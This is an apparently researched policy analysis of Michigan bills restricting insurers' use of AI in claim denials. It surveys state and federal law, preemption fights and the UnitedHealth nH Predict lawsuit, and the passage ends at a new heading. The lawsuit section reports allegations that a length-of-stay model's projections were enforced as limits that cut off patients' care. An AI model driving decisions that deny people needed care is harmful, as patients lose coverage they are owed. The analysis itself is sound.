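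Prosecutors seem unlikely to use this penalty. A health plan can't be jailed, a $500 fine would not deter one, and a plan facing charges would surely argue that an undefined term gave it no fair warning. The bill also applies to the state department itself, but the penalty is for "a person" who violates the act, which may not include a department. The state could more realistically enforce the bill through its contract with each Medicaid plan. The Legislature has used these contracts before, by forbidding the department to sign or renew one with a plan that won't follow the prompt-payment procedure. House Bill 4537 has no equivalent provision.

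Enforcement also depends on someone finding out that an insurer used AI. The bills don't require insurers to keep records of which reviews used AI, and they give DIFS no new power to audit the software. An investigator who saw only a denial letter with a physician's name on it would have no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

### What would make the bills a transparency measure?

Turning the bills into the measure that Fox 47 described would take several amendments, which could replace the ban or sit alongside it.

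The simplest would be to require any denial notice to tell the patient and the provider whether AI was used in the review and what it did. The 2022 law already requires an insurer that denies prior authorization to explain its reasons, the criteria behind them and how to appeal, so the Legislature could add AI use to that list and apply the same disclosure requirement to denied claims. The federal bill that Barrett helped to introduce would go further and give patients the AI-generated information itself. That would help the woman with back pain more than just being told that the insurer used AI, because she could see that the summary had left out her therapy.

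A second amendment could expand what insurers report to the state. Every June, insurers must already send DIFS their numbers of prior authorization requests, denials, appeals and reversals, along with the ten services they denied most and their ten most common reasons for denial. The Legislature could require separate figures for requests that AI had reviewed, and extend the report to claims. DIFS could then look more closely at insurers with a high rate of reversals among their AI-reviewed denials. But DIFS has to combine the figures and remove insurers' names before it publishes them, and the law treats the underlying data as trade secrets. Unless the Legislature changed those rules too, patients couldn't use the figures to choose between Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan and Priority Health.

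DIFS would also need authority to inspect and test the models and to get records from their vendors. Otherwise it would depend on what insurers know about their own tools, which is sometimes very little. All of this would require a definition of AI, preferably one that made clear whether fixed rules count.

The 2022 law excludes Medicaid, so Medicaid would need its own provisions. The Legislature could write the disclosure and reporting duties into the Social Welfare Act and make them a condition of every Medicaid plan's contract. The department could then refuse to renew the contract of any plan that hid its use of AI.

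## What does Michigan law already require of insurers?

In Michigan, an insurer can't lawfully let software alone deny a prior authorization request. Public Act 60 of 2022, which added section 2212e to the Insurance Code, allows only physicians or, for drugs, pharmacists to deny these requests.

The campaign for the law was about delay and paperwork. The Michigan State Medical Society's guide for clinicians, *Michigan's Prior Authorization Statute*, gives the goal as a quicker, more effective and more transparent process, and credits a coalition of more than 50 organizations led by the society. Robeznieks, in *How Michigan's prior-authorization reform law was passed*, recounts that the campaigners had patients describe how prior authorization had delayed their care. Section 2212e doesn't mention AI, but its physician requirement is the closest thing Michigan has to a limit on automated denials.

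### Who can refuse a request

Only a refusal has to go to a physician. A nurse or other health professional may review and approve a request. The section doesn't mention approvals by software. An insurer that automates them can argue that the provision allows health professionals to approve requests but doesn't prohibit other ways of approving them, and a patient whose request is approved within seconds has no reason to object.

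The physician who refuses a request can hold a license from another state and need not specialize in the patient's condition. The insurer's medical director, who must have a Michigan license, has general oversight of these decisions. The section doesn't set a minimum time for the physician to spend on a case or list what the physician must read.

According to Michigan DIFS's *Prior Authorization FAQ* (2023), the section's definition of prior authorization applies no matter when the provider makes the request, and has no express exception for patients already receiving care. So if a rehabilitation center asks a plan to cover another week, only a physician can refuse. It is less clear whether this requirement applies when a plan stops covering a stay without a new request from the center.

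### Criteria, notices and appeals

An insurer must base its prior authorization requirements on "peer-reviewed clinical review criteria". In this law, "peer-reviewed" means approved by a committee of clinicians, so the criteria need not have appeared in a journal. They must be based on evidence, account for unusual patients and allow exceptions, and the insurer must review them at least once a year. It can use criteria from a medical specialty society, or from a company that works with clinicians and is not paid directly based on the outcome of a decision. It can also write its own after consulting practicing physicians.

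The insurer has to post its criteria online, though it may keep a vendor's licensed criteria behind a password. The woman's doctor should therefore be able to find out in advance that her plan requires six weeks of physical therapy. If the plan adds a requirement for scans, it has to notify the doctors in its network at least 60 days beforehand.

These rules constrain predictive models more than language models. A denial notice must give the reasons for the denial and the related evidence-based criteria. A predictive model's estimate of a 20% chance that a clinician would find the scan necessary is not a clinical criterion, so the insurer could hardly give it as the reason. Using a language model to search the woman's records for therapy dates doesn't raise this problem, because the section regulates the standard the plan applies to her and lets the plan choose how to check her records.

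The denial notice must also list any further documents needed to support an appeal. If the claim was denied because a therapy record was missing, the patient and her doctor should learn that from the notice, but not whether AI had overlooked the record.

The person who reviews an appeal can't have taken part in the denial or have a direct financial stake in the result. To uphold the denial, the insurer needs a review by a physician in a specialty that typically handles the patient's condition, or in a similar one if it can't find the right specialist in time. The appeal reviewer must consider all pertinent medical records that the patient's provider has sent. Section 2212e places no equivalent duty on the physician who makes the first decision. That physician could rely on an AI summary that left out the woman's therapy, and she might have to appeal before anyone was required to consider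 her full record.

### When silence counts as approval

A non-urgent request counts as granted if the insurer doesn't respond within seven calendar days. For an urgent request, the limit is 72 hours. The provider certifies that a request is urgent, which under the law means that the patient's condition may seriously endanger life, health or recovery, or that going without the care could cause serious harm.

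The insurer can avoid automatic approval by asking for more information. If it asks for the woman's therapy records on the sixth day and her doctor's office needs ten days to get them from the clinic, the insurer has another seven days from the day the office sends them. A request with a one-week limit can therefore take more than three weeks. An approval lasts at least 60 days.

This rule already protects patients against one kind of AI delay. If a model sets a request aside for human review and nobody reviews it by the deadline, the request is approved by default. The rule doesn't protect patients from a model that requests more records in every uncertain case, as long as those requests go out on time.

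### What the reported figures can show

Michigan DIFS's *Reports* page includes a 2025 annual report on prior authorization, compiled from figures that insurers must submit. DIFS also wants insurers to count requests that an outside administrator or a pharmacy benefit manager (a company that runs drug coverage) handled for them. None of the required figures concerns AI, so even if denials rose sharply across the state, DIFS could not tell from the figures whether an AI model played a part.

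The combined, anonymous statewide figures don't show how much denial rates differ between insurers. CareSource's *Michigan Marketplace 2025 Interoperability Prior Authorization Report* shows that it denied 3,962 non-urgent requests, or 28% of those it decided. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan denied 4.4%. The two may require authorization for different services and have different kinds of members, so the gap doesn't prove that CareSource is stricter with similar patients. Still, a regulator or a customer would want to ask about it.

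CareSource approved 65 non-urgent requests after an appeal, which it reports as 30%. If 30% is the share of appeals that succeeded, patients and doctors appealed only about 217 denials, or roughly one in 18.

### External review

A patient who loses an internal appeal can ask DIFS for an external review. The Michigan Legislature's *Patient's Right to Independent Review Act* (2000), or Public Act 251, covers care that an insurer refuses in advance and claims that it denies afterwards. The patient must file within 120 days of the insurer's notice. She must normally finish the internal appeal first, but can go straight to DIFS if the insurer misses its own deadline or seriously breaches the appeal procedure.

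DIFS has five business days to check that the request qualifies. If the dispute is about medical necessity, DIFS assigns it to an independent review organization. The reviewer must be an expert in treating the patient's condition and have spent most of the previous year in active practice. The organization makes a recommendation within 14 days. The director of DIFS then checks that it fits the terms of the policy and issues a decision within seven business days. This review can take about a month, and the internal appeal can take another 30 days for a scan that has not happened yet. The woman could therefore wait two months for a final answer even if everyone met the deadlines.

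In urgent cases, the organization has 36 hours to make its recommendation and the director has another 24 hours to decide. A physician must confirm that waiting for the insurer's own expedited appeal would seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover. This faster review is not available to a patient who has already had the care.

When the dispute is only about the contract, such as whether a policy covers a service or whether a billing code is accurate, the director may decide it without the independent organization. In either kind of case, the insurer's earlier conclusions don't bind the reviewer, including a model's wrong inference or the judgment of a physician who accepted it.

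The insurer must also send the reviewer the documents and "any information considered" in making its decision within seven business days. If it doesn't, the director may reverse the denial. An AI summary that the insurer's physician read before refusing the scan would seem to fall within this duty, and a reviewer who compared it with the clinic notes could see what it had left out. A model's score is less clearly covered if it only determined which requests went to a physician. The act requires DIFS to forward the patient's additional evidence to the insurer, but its rules for the review don't require anyone to send the insurer's file to the patient, so she may win without learning that AI was involved.

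Appeals rose 22% in 2024, according to Michigan DIFS's *More Michiganders Are Appealing Denied Health Insurance Claims* (2025). In Michigan DIFS's *Michigan Department of Insurance and Financial Services Reminds Consumers of Their Right* (2026), its director, Anita Fox, says the number of people getting a review has more than doubled since 2020. Neither announcement gives the number of appeals or mentions AI. The growth could come from more denials or from greater awareness of the right to appeal, which DIFS has been advertising.

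External review can correct only the denials that patients contest, and most patients don't contest them. NAIC's *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025), a draft on which Michigan officials commented, cites figures from Pennsylvania's individual insurance market, where insurers denied 2,135,041 claims and received 3,156 internal appeals, or about one for every 680 denials. Nearly half of those appeals succeeded. Michigan's rate may differ, but if an insurer's software wrongly denied thousands of small claims, few of them would probably reach DIFS.

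DIFS publishes its decisions on its *PRIRA Orders* page, named for the act's initials. According to the page, each order covers the health plan, the treatment in question and the policy's benefits. Someone looking for a pattern in one insurer's denials could learn more from these orders than from the anonymous annual report.

### What happens when an insurer runs late

An insurer faces much milder consequences for missing the 45-day deadline to pay a clean claim than for ignoring a prior authorization request.

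| What the insurer must do | Deadline | If it misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a non-urgent prior authorization request | 7 calendar days | The request counts as granted |
| Respond to an urgent request | 72 hours | The request counts as granted |
| Decide an internal appeal before care | 30 days | The patient can go to DIFS |
| Decide an internal appeal after care | 60 days | The patient can go to DIFS |
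| Pay a clean claim | 45 days | It owes interest at 12% a year |
| Send its file for a standard external review | 7 business days | DIFS may reverse the denial |

On a $1,000 claim, a month's delay would cost the insurer about $10 in interest. A fraud model that delayed many honest claims could therefore cost the insurer little.

Under the independent review act, an insurer's failure to answer a request on time counts as an adverse determination, which the patient can appeal. For prior authorization, section 2212e is far more useful to the patient because the request is approved if the insurer misses the deadline, so she doesn't have to appeal.

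### The 2024 bulletin on AI

Michigan DIFS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), issued in August 2024 as Bulletin 2024-20-INS, sets out how the department expects insurers to manage AI. It covers every kind of insurance, including health plans, and follows a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in December 2023 for states to issue under their own laws. The accompanying announcement, Michigan DIFS's *DIFS Issues Bulletin to Address Use of AI in the Insurance Industry* (2024), lists coverage determinations among the decisions the bulletin is meant to address.

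DIFS defines AI as a branch of computer science that uses systems to perform functions "normally associated with human intelligence", such as reasoning and learning. It defines an "AI System" as a machine-based system that can produce predictions, recommendations, content or other output that influences decisions. Language models that summarize records and predictive models that score claims clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether fixed rules do. DIFS separately defines an algorithm as a set of rules that gives a prescribed result, which suggests that a simple rule is not AI, yet a program that applies such rules can also produce a recommendation. If legislators copied these definitions into Rheingans's bills, it would be unclear whether an insurer could still use ordinary claims software to reject a duplicate bill.

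The bulletin applies to decisions "made or supported by" AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by having a physician sign the denial. DIFS interprets existing law as forbidding inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory decisions, whatever tools the insurer uses.

DIFS expects each insurer to have a written program for using AI responsibly, led by senior managers who answer to the board. The program should cover AI used in claims payment, fraud detection, pricing and marketing, including tools from vendors. An insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, test them, and check whether their accuracy declines as conditions change. The controls can be lighter where the risk to consumers is lower, which depends partly on how much humans are involved in the final decision.

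During an investigation, DIFS may ask for the written program, the inventory, information about the data used for a particular model, and the model's test results. It may also ask for vendor contracts, any vendor audits, and evidence that the insurer looked into a product before buying it. The insurer that told the NAIC it was still waiting to hear what type of model eviCore had sold it would have had trouble providing some of this information.

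### Does any rule require disclosure?

Paragraph 1.9 of the bulletin comes close to the transparency that Fox 47 described. An insurer's program should include procedures for "notice to impacted consumers that AI Systems are in use" and for giving them access to an appropriate level of information. DIFS doesn't specify when the notice should arrive or what it should contain. A sentence in a denial letter would help a patient most, but an insurer could argue that a general statement on its website was enough.

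An insurer doesn't break the law just by failing to tell patients that it uses AI. DIFS used "should" in the paragraph on notice, and it closes the bulletin by explaining that its goal is "not to prescribe specific practices" and that insurers may show compliance with the law in other ways. The binding duties come from the statutes the bulletin cites, which cover unfair trade practices, corporate governance reports and insurance rates. DIFS doesn't identify anything in them that requires an insurer to tell a patient about AI. To penalize an insurer, DIFS would have to show a violation of one of those statutes. It might be able to do so if an insurer promised human decisions and then let software deny claims, because the trade practices law forbids deceptive acts.

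Fox 47 was therefore right that no regulation makes insurers tell Michigan patients when they use AI. But its report didn't mention that the state's regulator, DIFS, had already been asking insurers for such notice for a year and a half. Insurers must also report to the state on how they oversee AI that affects consumers, because DIFS reads the corporate governance law as covering that oversight. This reporting may help an examiner, but it doesn't give patients any notice they can read.

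The bulletin probably influences insurers more than its wording suggests, because DIFS licenses them and has told them which documents to have ready. DIFS's *2024 Bulletins* page marks bulletins that have been replaced by later ones, and this one is not marked. But there is no public sign that DIFS has disciplined an insurer over AI under the bulletin or tested whether insurers follow paragraph 1.9. It may have asked questions during examinations without announcing them.

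### Where the bills would go further

The clearest gap in current law concerns care that a patient has already received. Suppose the woman's plan did not require prior authorization for the scan but decides afterward that she didn't need the scan. The physician requirement in section 2212e doesn't apply because nobody requested authorization, so that section would not stop the insurer from letting a model make the first decision. She can appeal and then go to DIFS. House Bill 4536 would bar the insurer from letting a model make that first decision, even if "claim" is read narrowly to mean only a bill for care already given.

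But the bill would not extend the physician requirement to those claims. If it passed and the courts read it narrowly, only a physician could refuse a scan in advance, though the insurer could use AI to help the physician. After the scan, the insurer could not deny the claim based on an AI review, but it could leave the decision to a clerk or a fixed rule.

Current law also allows AI to inform a physician's denial. Section 2212e requires the physician to make the determination, and a physician who adopts a model's recommendation after a brief look has arguably done so, whether or not that review protects patients in practice. The bills would forbid such a denial only under the broad reading.

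Medicaid patients have the least protection under these state laws. Section 2212e excludes Medicaid, so its physician requirement and its rule that unanswered requests count as approved don't apply, although federal Medicaid rules set their own requirements. The independent review act excludes the state department that runs Medicaid but has no similar exclusion for the private plans the department hires. The act also covers health maintenance organizations in general, so some Medicaid patients may be able to use external review. The DIFS bulletin likewise applies to health maintenance organizations but not to the department.

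If a court decided that "claim" includes a prior authorization request, House Bill 4537 would change more for Medicaid patients than House Bill 4536 would for privately insured patients, who already have the physician requirement. Otherwise, neither bill would help a Medicaid patient whose plan used AI to refuse a scan in advance.

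## Whose coverage would the bills reach, and could federal law override them?

House Bill 4536 would protect people whose care an insurer pays for under a policy issued or renewed in Michigan, and House Bill 4537 would protect people on Medicaid. Neither bill would apply to Medicare claims or to the many workers whose employers pay claims themselves.

### Who falls under which bill

| Type of coverage | Which bill would apply | What federal law requires |
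|---|---|---|
| Individual policy | HB 4536 | Appeal standards under the Affordable Care Act |
| Fully insured employer plan | HB 4536 | "Full and fair" review under ERISA |
| Self-funded employer plan | Neither | "Full and fair" review under ERISA |
| Medicaid, including managed care | HB 4537 | A person with suitable expertise decides denials |
| Medicare Advantage | Neither | Attention to individual circumstances, and professional review of medical denials |
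| Traditional Medicare | Neither | Medicare's own claims and appeal rules |

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) is the federal law on private employers' benefit plans. It matters here because employer coverage comes in two forms. In a fully insured plan, the employer buys a policy and the insurer bears the cost of claims. In a self-funded plan, the employer bears the cost and often hires an insurer to do the paperwork. A patient's insurance card could show the same company's name in either case, so she would have to ask her employer or read the plan documents to find out which kind she had.

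Most workers with employer coverage nationwide are in self-funded plans, according to KFF. If Michigan resembles the country, House Bill 4536 would reach fewer than half of the workers insured through their jobs, plus the people who buy their own policies. Insurers' membership totals are a poor guide to how many people the bill would reach. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's total, for example, may include people in plans it only administers.

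In a hypothetical group of 1,000 residents, 500 have employer coverage, 50 have individual policies, 200 have Medicaid, 200 have Medicare and 50 have something else or nothing. If 300 of the 500 with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, House Bill 4536 would apply to the other 200 plus the 50 with individual policies, or 25% of residents. House Bill 4537 would apply to the 200 with Medicaid, or 20%. If 350 of the 500 are in self-funded plans, the share under House Bill 4536 falls to 20%.

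Those numbers are invented to show the method. A real estimate for Michigan would need current state enrollment for each group and would have to count people with both Medicare and Medicaid only once. The self-funded share would probably be the least certain input, since patients often don't know whether their plan is self-funded.

### Why state law stops at self-funded plans

Three clauses of ERISA determine which employer health plans Michigan can regulate. The first overrides state laws that "relate to" private employers' benefit plans. The second makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, which is why Michigan can regulate the policies that employers buy. The third bars states from treating an employer's plan as an insurer in order to use that exception. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the US Supreme Court read the three together and held that state insurance laws do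 not apply to self-funded plans.

House Bill 4536's wording leaves out self-funded employer plans, and ERISA would make that omission hard for the Michigan Legislature to fix. If the Legislature extended the bill to insurers that only "administer" a plan, an employer could object that the state was dictating how its plan decides claims. KFF expects that ERISA would likely preempt, or displace, state AI laws that relate to claims review in self-funded plans. The limits of preemption do change, and courts are still deciding how far states can regulate the companies that run drug coverage for these plans.

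For fully insured plans, the bill looks fairly safe from being overridden by federal law. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that gave patients an independent review when a health maintenance organization refused care, even though the patient in the case had coverage through an employer. A rule about how insurers may decide claims seems to be the same kind of law. The Court has been much less tolerant of state laws that let patients in employer plans sue for damages over a denied benefit, because ERISA has its own remedies. House Bill 4536 creates no right to sue, so it avoids that objection.

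### What ERISA offers instead

ERISA requires employer plans, insured or not, to give every denied claim a "full and fair" review. KFF notes that no guidance or updated regulation yet explains what the phrase means for AI, but the Labor Department's existing claims regulation sets some requirements for the review. Whoever decides an appeal can't be the person who made the denial or that person's subordinate, and can't defer to the first decision. If the denial rested on medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional with appropriate training.

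None of that applies to the first decision. This regulation alone would let software deny the woman's scan and would require consulting a professional only if she appealed.

The regulation is more helpful on disclosure. A patient who asks can get free copies of the information the plan considered or generated in deciding the claim. That seems to include an AI summary of the woman's records, though she would have to know to ask. A model's score is again less clearly covered.

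Employers also have a fiduciary duty to act in the interest of the people in the plan and to monitor the vendors they hire. An employer whose administrator used an unreliable model could in theory breach that duty. But KFF reports that the duty has rarely been applied to health plans, and that patients who sued their employers over it have not succeeded so far. The Labor Department has had more success, settling the case over bulk denials, which included an alleged breach of fiduciary duty.

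### Medicare and the WISeR pilot

House Bill 4536 would likely not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, even though private insurers sell them and several of those insurers also sell ordinary policies in Michigan. Congress has provided that the federal standards for these plans supersede state law, except for state licensing and solvency rules, which do not include a ban on using AI to deny claims.

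KFF explains that federal regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 bar Medicare Advantage plans from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that doesn't consider the patient's individual circumstances. They also require a health care professional to review any denial on medical grounds. A plan may use a model to estimate that a stroke patient will need 17 days of rehabilitation, but it can't end coverage on day 17 without checking the patient's condition, such as whether they can walk.

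So federal law already gives an older patient in Michigan a rule on AI that it doesn't give most of her working neighbors. The rule is weaker than the broad reading of Rheingans's bills because it lets a professional use the software's output. It also doesn't require the plan to tell her about the software. The federal government proposed further rules in 2024 on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them.

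The Office of Rep. Greg Murphy (2026) announced in July that Murphy and Herb Conaway, both physicians in the US House, had introduced a bipartisan bill to tighten the rule on AI in Medicare Advantage prior authorization. Under the Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act, a physician would have to attest that they had used independent judgment and that AI had not generated or dictated the denial, according to the Office of Rep. Herb Conaway. The federal health department could audit plans' algorithms, internal policies and overturn rates. The audits would probably be more useful than the attestation, which is easy to sign.

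The federal government has been moving toward AI review in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly. Under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies use AI to help decide prior authorization requests for selected services in six states, including Ohio but not Michigan. Traditional Medicare has historically required little prior authorization, so the pilot adds a step for many patients in those states.

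*Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, published by the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, shortly before the pilot's planned start on 1 January 2026, argues that the pilot matters well beyond its six states. It predicts that states will find vendors' products far harder to regulate once vendors can describe them as the federally accepted standard. This prediction is more about politics than law, but it is plausible, because an insurer opposing a ban in Michigan could fairly ask why the state should forbid something the federal government is paying for.

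The American Medical Association has strongly criticized WISeR, and members of both chambers of Congress have introduced bills to stop it. One, U.S. Congress' *Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act* (2025), would prohibit the pilot and any similar test of prior authorization in traditional Medicare. Despite its title, the bill's stated purpose is to block prior authorization there whether or not AI is involved. Outsiders still know little about how the tools work, and KFF reports that attempts to get information about them have led to litigation.

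### Medicaid

Medicaid is the only large federal program in which Michigan has much room to legislate, because the state runs it jointly with the federal government and contracts with its private plans.

A federal rule for Medicaid managed care requires that any decision to deny services be made by "an individual" with appropriate expertise. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a program is not an individual in any ordinary sense, so a Medicaid plan that let software deny a scan would seem to violate it. This partly makes up for Medicaid's exclusion from Michigan's physician-review rule, though neither rule specifies how closely the person must review the case.

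House Bill 4537 would be stricter than the federal rule if "based on" is read broadly. The two rules shouldn't conflict, since a plan could obey both by having a qualified person decide without AI.

Michigan could also act without a new statute. States can use their Medicaid managed care contracts, which the federal Medicaid agency reviews and approves, to make plans disclose their use of AI in prior authorization. For Medicaid patients, that would bring the transparency Fox 47 described sooner than amending House Bill 4537 would.

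### The attempt to displace state AI laws

Beyond existing federal law, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. If they succeed, they could override a Michigan ban passed now.

Congressional Republicans put a 10-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Supporters tried again later that year, but failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. Opponents included Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who called the defense bill version "a terrible provision", according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

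President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, and the Federal Register published it five days later as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including ones to refer to the task force. It also directed federal agencies to look for ways to withhold grants from states with such laws.

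### Why the order can't void a Michigan statute

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, not a law passed by Congress. The Institute for Law & AI says that presidents generally can't override state laws on their own, and that this order doesn't claim to. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said much the same before the order came out. If the Michigan Legislature passed House Bill 4536, the order would not exempt insurers from it.

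To override a Michigan law, the federal government would need more than an executive order. It could sue and persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. A federal agency could also issue a regulation that conflicts with the law. Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation* that a valid regulation can preempt a state law, although an executive order can't. But an agency can regulate only where Congress has given it the power. Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) reports that the order directs the Federal Trade Commission to displace state laws through its authority over deceptive business practices, but legal experts doubt that this authority extends that far.

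A lawsuit against a law like House Bill 4536 would have weak grounds. One of the task force's assigned theories is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. Sehgal thought this would probably fail against state AI laws generally, since they don't seem designed to discriminate against out-of-state businesses. The Michigan bill would treat Ohio and Michigan insurers the same. The order also contains an objection to laws that interfere with AI models' "truthful outputs", but the bill would restrict what an insurer does with a claim, not what a model can output.

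IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, written for insurance agents, concludes that the order gives the Justice Department no new powers and makes state laws no easier to challenge. The National Health Law Program agrees that the order can't preempt state law but worries that states may weaken or drop their protections to avoid a fight. It advises watching for that in 2026.

The order's threat to grants may put more pressure on states than a court challenge would, because a state could lose the money even if no court struck down its law. Axios reports that the order puts grants for internet access at risk, and that withholding them over an unrelated AI policy could violate Congress's power over spending. Michigan legislators would have to weigh the risk of losing grants against the benefits of a bill that covers only some of the state's patients.

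### The 2026 framework and the drafts in Congress

The order also called for a legislative recommendation, evidently because only Congress could achieve the order's aims. The administration released the resulting National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence in 2026. KFF finds few details in it and nothing specific to health care or claims. The framework urges Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

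Rheingans's bills are meant to protect consumers, but they are not general laws, because they single out AI. Michigan's existing physician requirement for prior authorization does not single out AI, so it would be much easier to defend than the bills if Congress ever preempted state "AI laws". A legislator worried about preemption might do better to require a human decision on every medical denial than to forbid the use of AI.

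Two drafts followed. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released one that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preempted laws as those related to AI development. An insurer that runs a model on claims is using AI, not developing it, so on that description a Michigan ban would probably survive. That would be harder to argue if the insurer had built its own model, although the Michigan bill would still regulate only what the insurer did with claims.

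A draft bill from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026). Whether it would override a state's rules for its insurers would depend on definitions that were still being negotiated.

Neither draft is known to have become law by early December 2026. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Democrats then won control of Congress from January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, reports plans for bills on independent testing of advanced models, liability for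 harm and data centers' electricity costs, but none on coverage decisions.

The change of control makes a sweeping ban on state laws less likely but doesn't rule one out. Trahan, who plans to sponsor some of the new bills, had already accepted a three-year preemption as part of a bargain. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and could veto anything the Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. One analyst told Reuters that Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to bills that must pass every year. Supporters of preemption tried this in 2025.

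### Would insurance regulation be spared?

State insurance laws have a protection from federal override that most state AI laws lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to that business. In *Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the Supreme Court counted the performance of insurance contracts as part of that business, and insurers perform their contracts by paying or denying claims. A general federal law against state AI rules that did not mention insurance would therefore probably not override House Bill 4536.

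The protection is only a rule for how courts interpret acts of Congress. Congress can avoid it by naming insurance in a statute, and the rule does not stop the administration from withholding a grant.

House Bill 4537 would need a different defense against preemption, because a state's Medicaid program is not an ordinary insurance business. The 2025 order told those drafting its legislative proposal not to recommend preempting state laws on a state government's own procurement and use of AI. A rule for the Michigan health department and the plans it hires would arguably fit that exception, but Congress doesn't have to follow any part of the order.

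KFF considers the whole matter unresolved and expects any federal bill to involve a fight over which state powers in health care and insurance to keep.

### The Doctors Not AI Act

The federal proposal closest to Rheingans's bills, the Doctors Not AI Act (H.R. 10210), would add protections instead of removing them. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, introduced it on 1 September 2026 with Democrat Kim Schrier of Washington and two Republicans, Tom Barrett of Michigan and Buddy Carter of Georgia.

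The federal bill would reach more health plans than the Michigan bills. According to its official title, as given in FastDemocracy's *HR 10210* (2026), it would amend ERISA, the Public Health Service Act and the tax code to regulate AI in claims review by group health plans and by insurers selling group or individual coverage. Group health plans include self-funded ones, so the bill would protect workers whether an employer or an insurer pays their claims, including workers whom House Bill 4536 could not protect. The title doesn't mention Medicare or Medicaid, which have their own statutes.

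The bill is also more precise about AI's role. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Landsman's *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (2026), insurers could use AI to help process claims, but the licensed professional who decides that care is not medically necessary would have to review the patient's circumstances independently. The insurer's disclosure of its AI use would go into the administrative record. A physician who read an AI summary, checked it against the clinic notes and then refused the scan would comply with this bill, but the same denial would be illegal under the broad reading of House Bill 4536.

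*Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, Skeete's entry on a student-run site that uses AI to summarize bills, describes further requirements. The professional could not presume that the AI's output was valid, and the denial notice would have to state what the AI did and give the reviewer's credentials. The bill would also count AI review as a "treatment limitation" under the federal rules on mental health parity, which bar plans from limiting mental health care more strictly than other medical care. A plan could then violate those rules by using a harsher model for therapy claims than for surgery claims. The sponsors' announcement confirms the aim of protecting mental health care but not this mechanism.

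If the federal bill, H.R. 10210, and Michigan's House Bill 4536 both passed, both could probably apply to fully insured plans. The part of the Public Health Service Act that H.R. 10210 would amend generally lets states impose stricter requirements on insurers, as long as these don't prevent the federal requirements from applying. An insurer in Michigan would then have to follow both laws, using AI in a denial only as far as the state ban allowed and disclosing any such use.

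The House referred H.R. 10210 to the Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, and Education and Workforce committees on the day Landsman introduced it. Skeete's entry still listed it as "Introduced" on 8 October. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

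## What is the evidence that AI leads to wrongful denials?

Most of the public evidence comes from lawsuits and appeal statistics, and most of it concerns Medicare Advantage, which Rheingans's bills would not cover. This evidence shows that insurers often refuse care and then approve it on appeal, but it is much less informative about whether AI is the reason. Attributing a wrongful denial to AI would require knowing that the software influenced the decision and that a person working without it would have approved the care.

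### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known case is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which relatives of two deceased Medicare Advantage patients filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. More patients had joined it by April 2024. Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 July and stopped on 20 July, although his physical therapist's notes still recorded paralysis and weakness. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

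The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a length-of-stay model from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. They say the model compares each patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients, then produces a target discharge date. Citing the health news site STAT, they allege that managers told staff to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the projected length, and disciplined or fired employees who departed from the projections.

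On a 17-day projection, 1% is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. It would still put pressure on staff, because every patient who stayed a week longer than projected would have to be offset by others who left early.

An estimate like this can be right on average but badly wrong for individuals. If half of 100 similar patients need 12 days of care and half need 28, the average is 20 days. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 20 would cut off 50 patients eight days early. The plaintiffs mainly accuse UnitedHealth of using the estimate as a limit in this way.

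### Where the 90% error rate comes from

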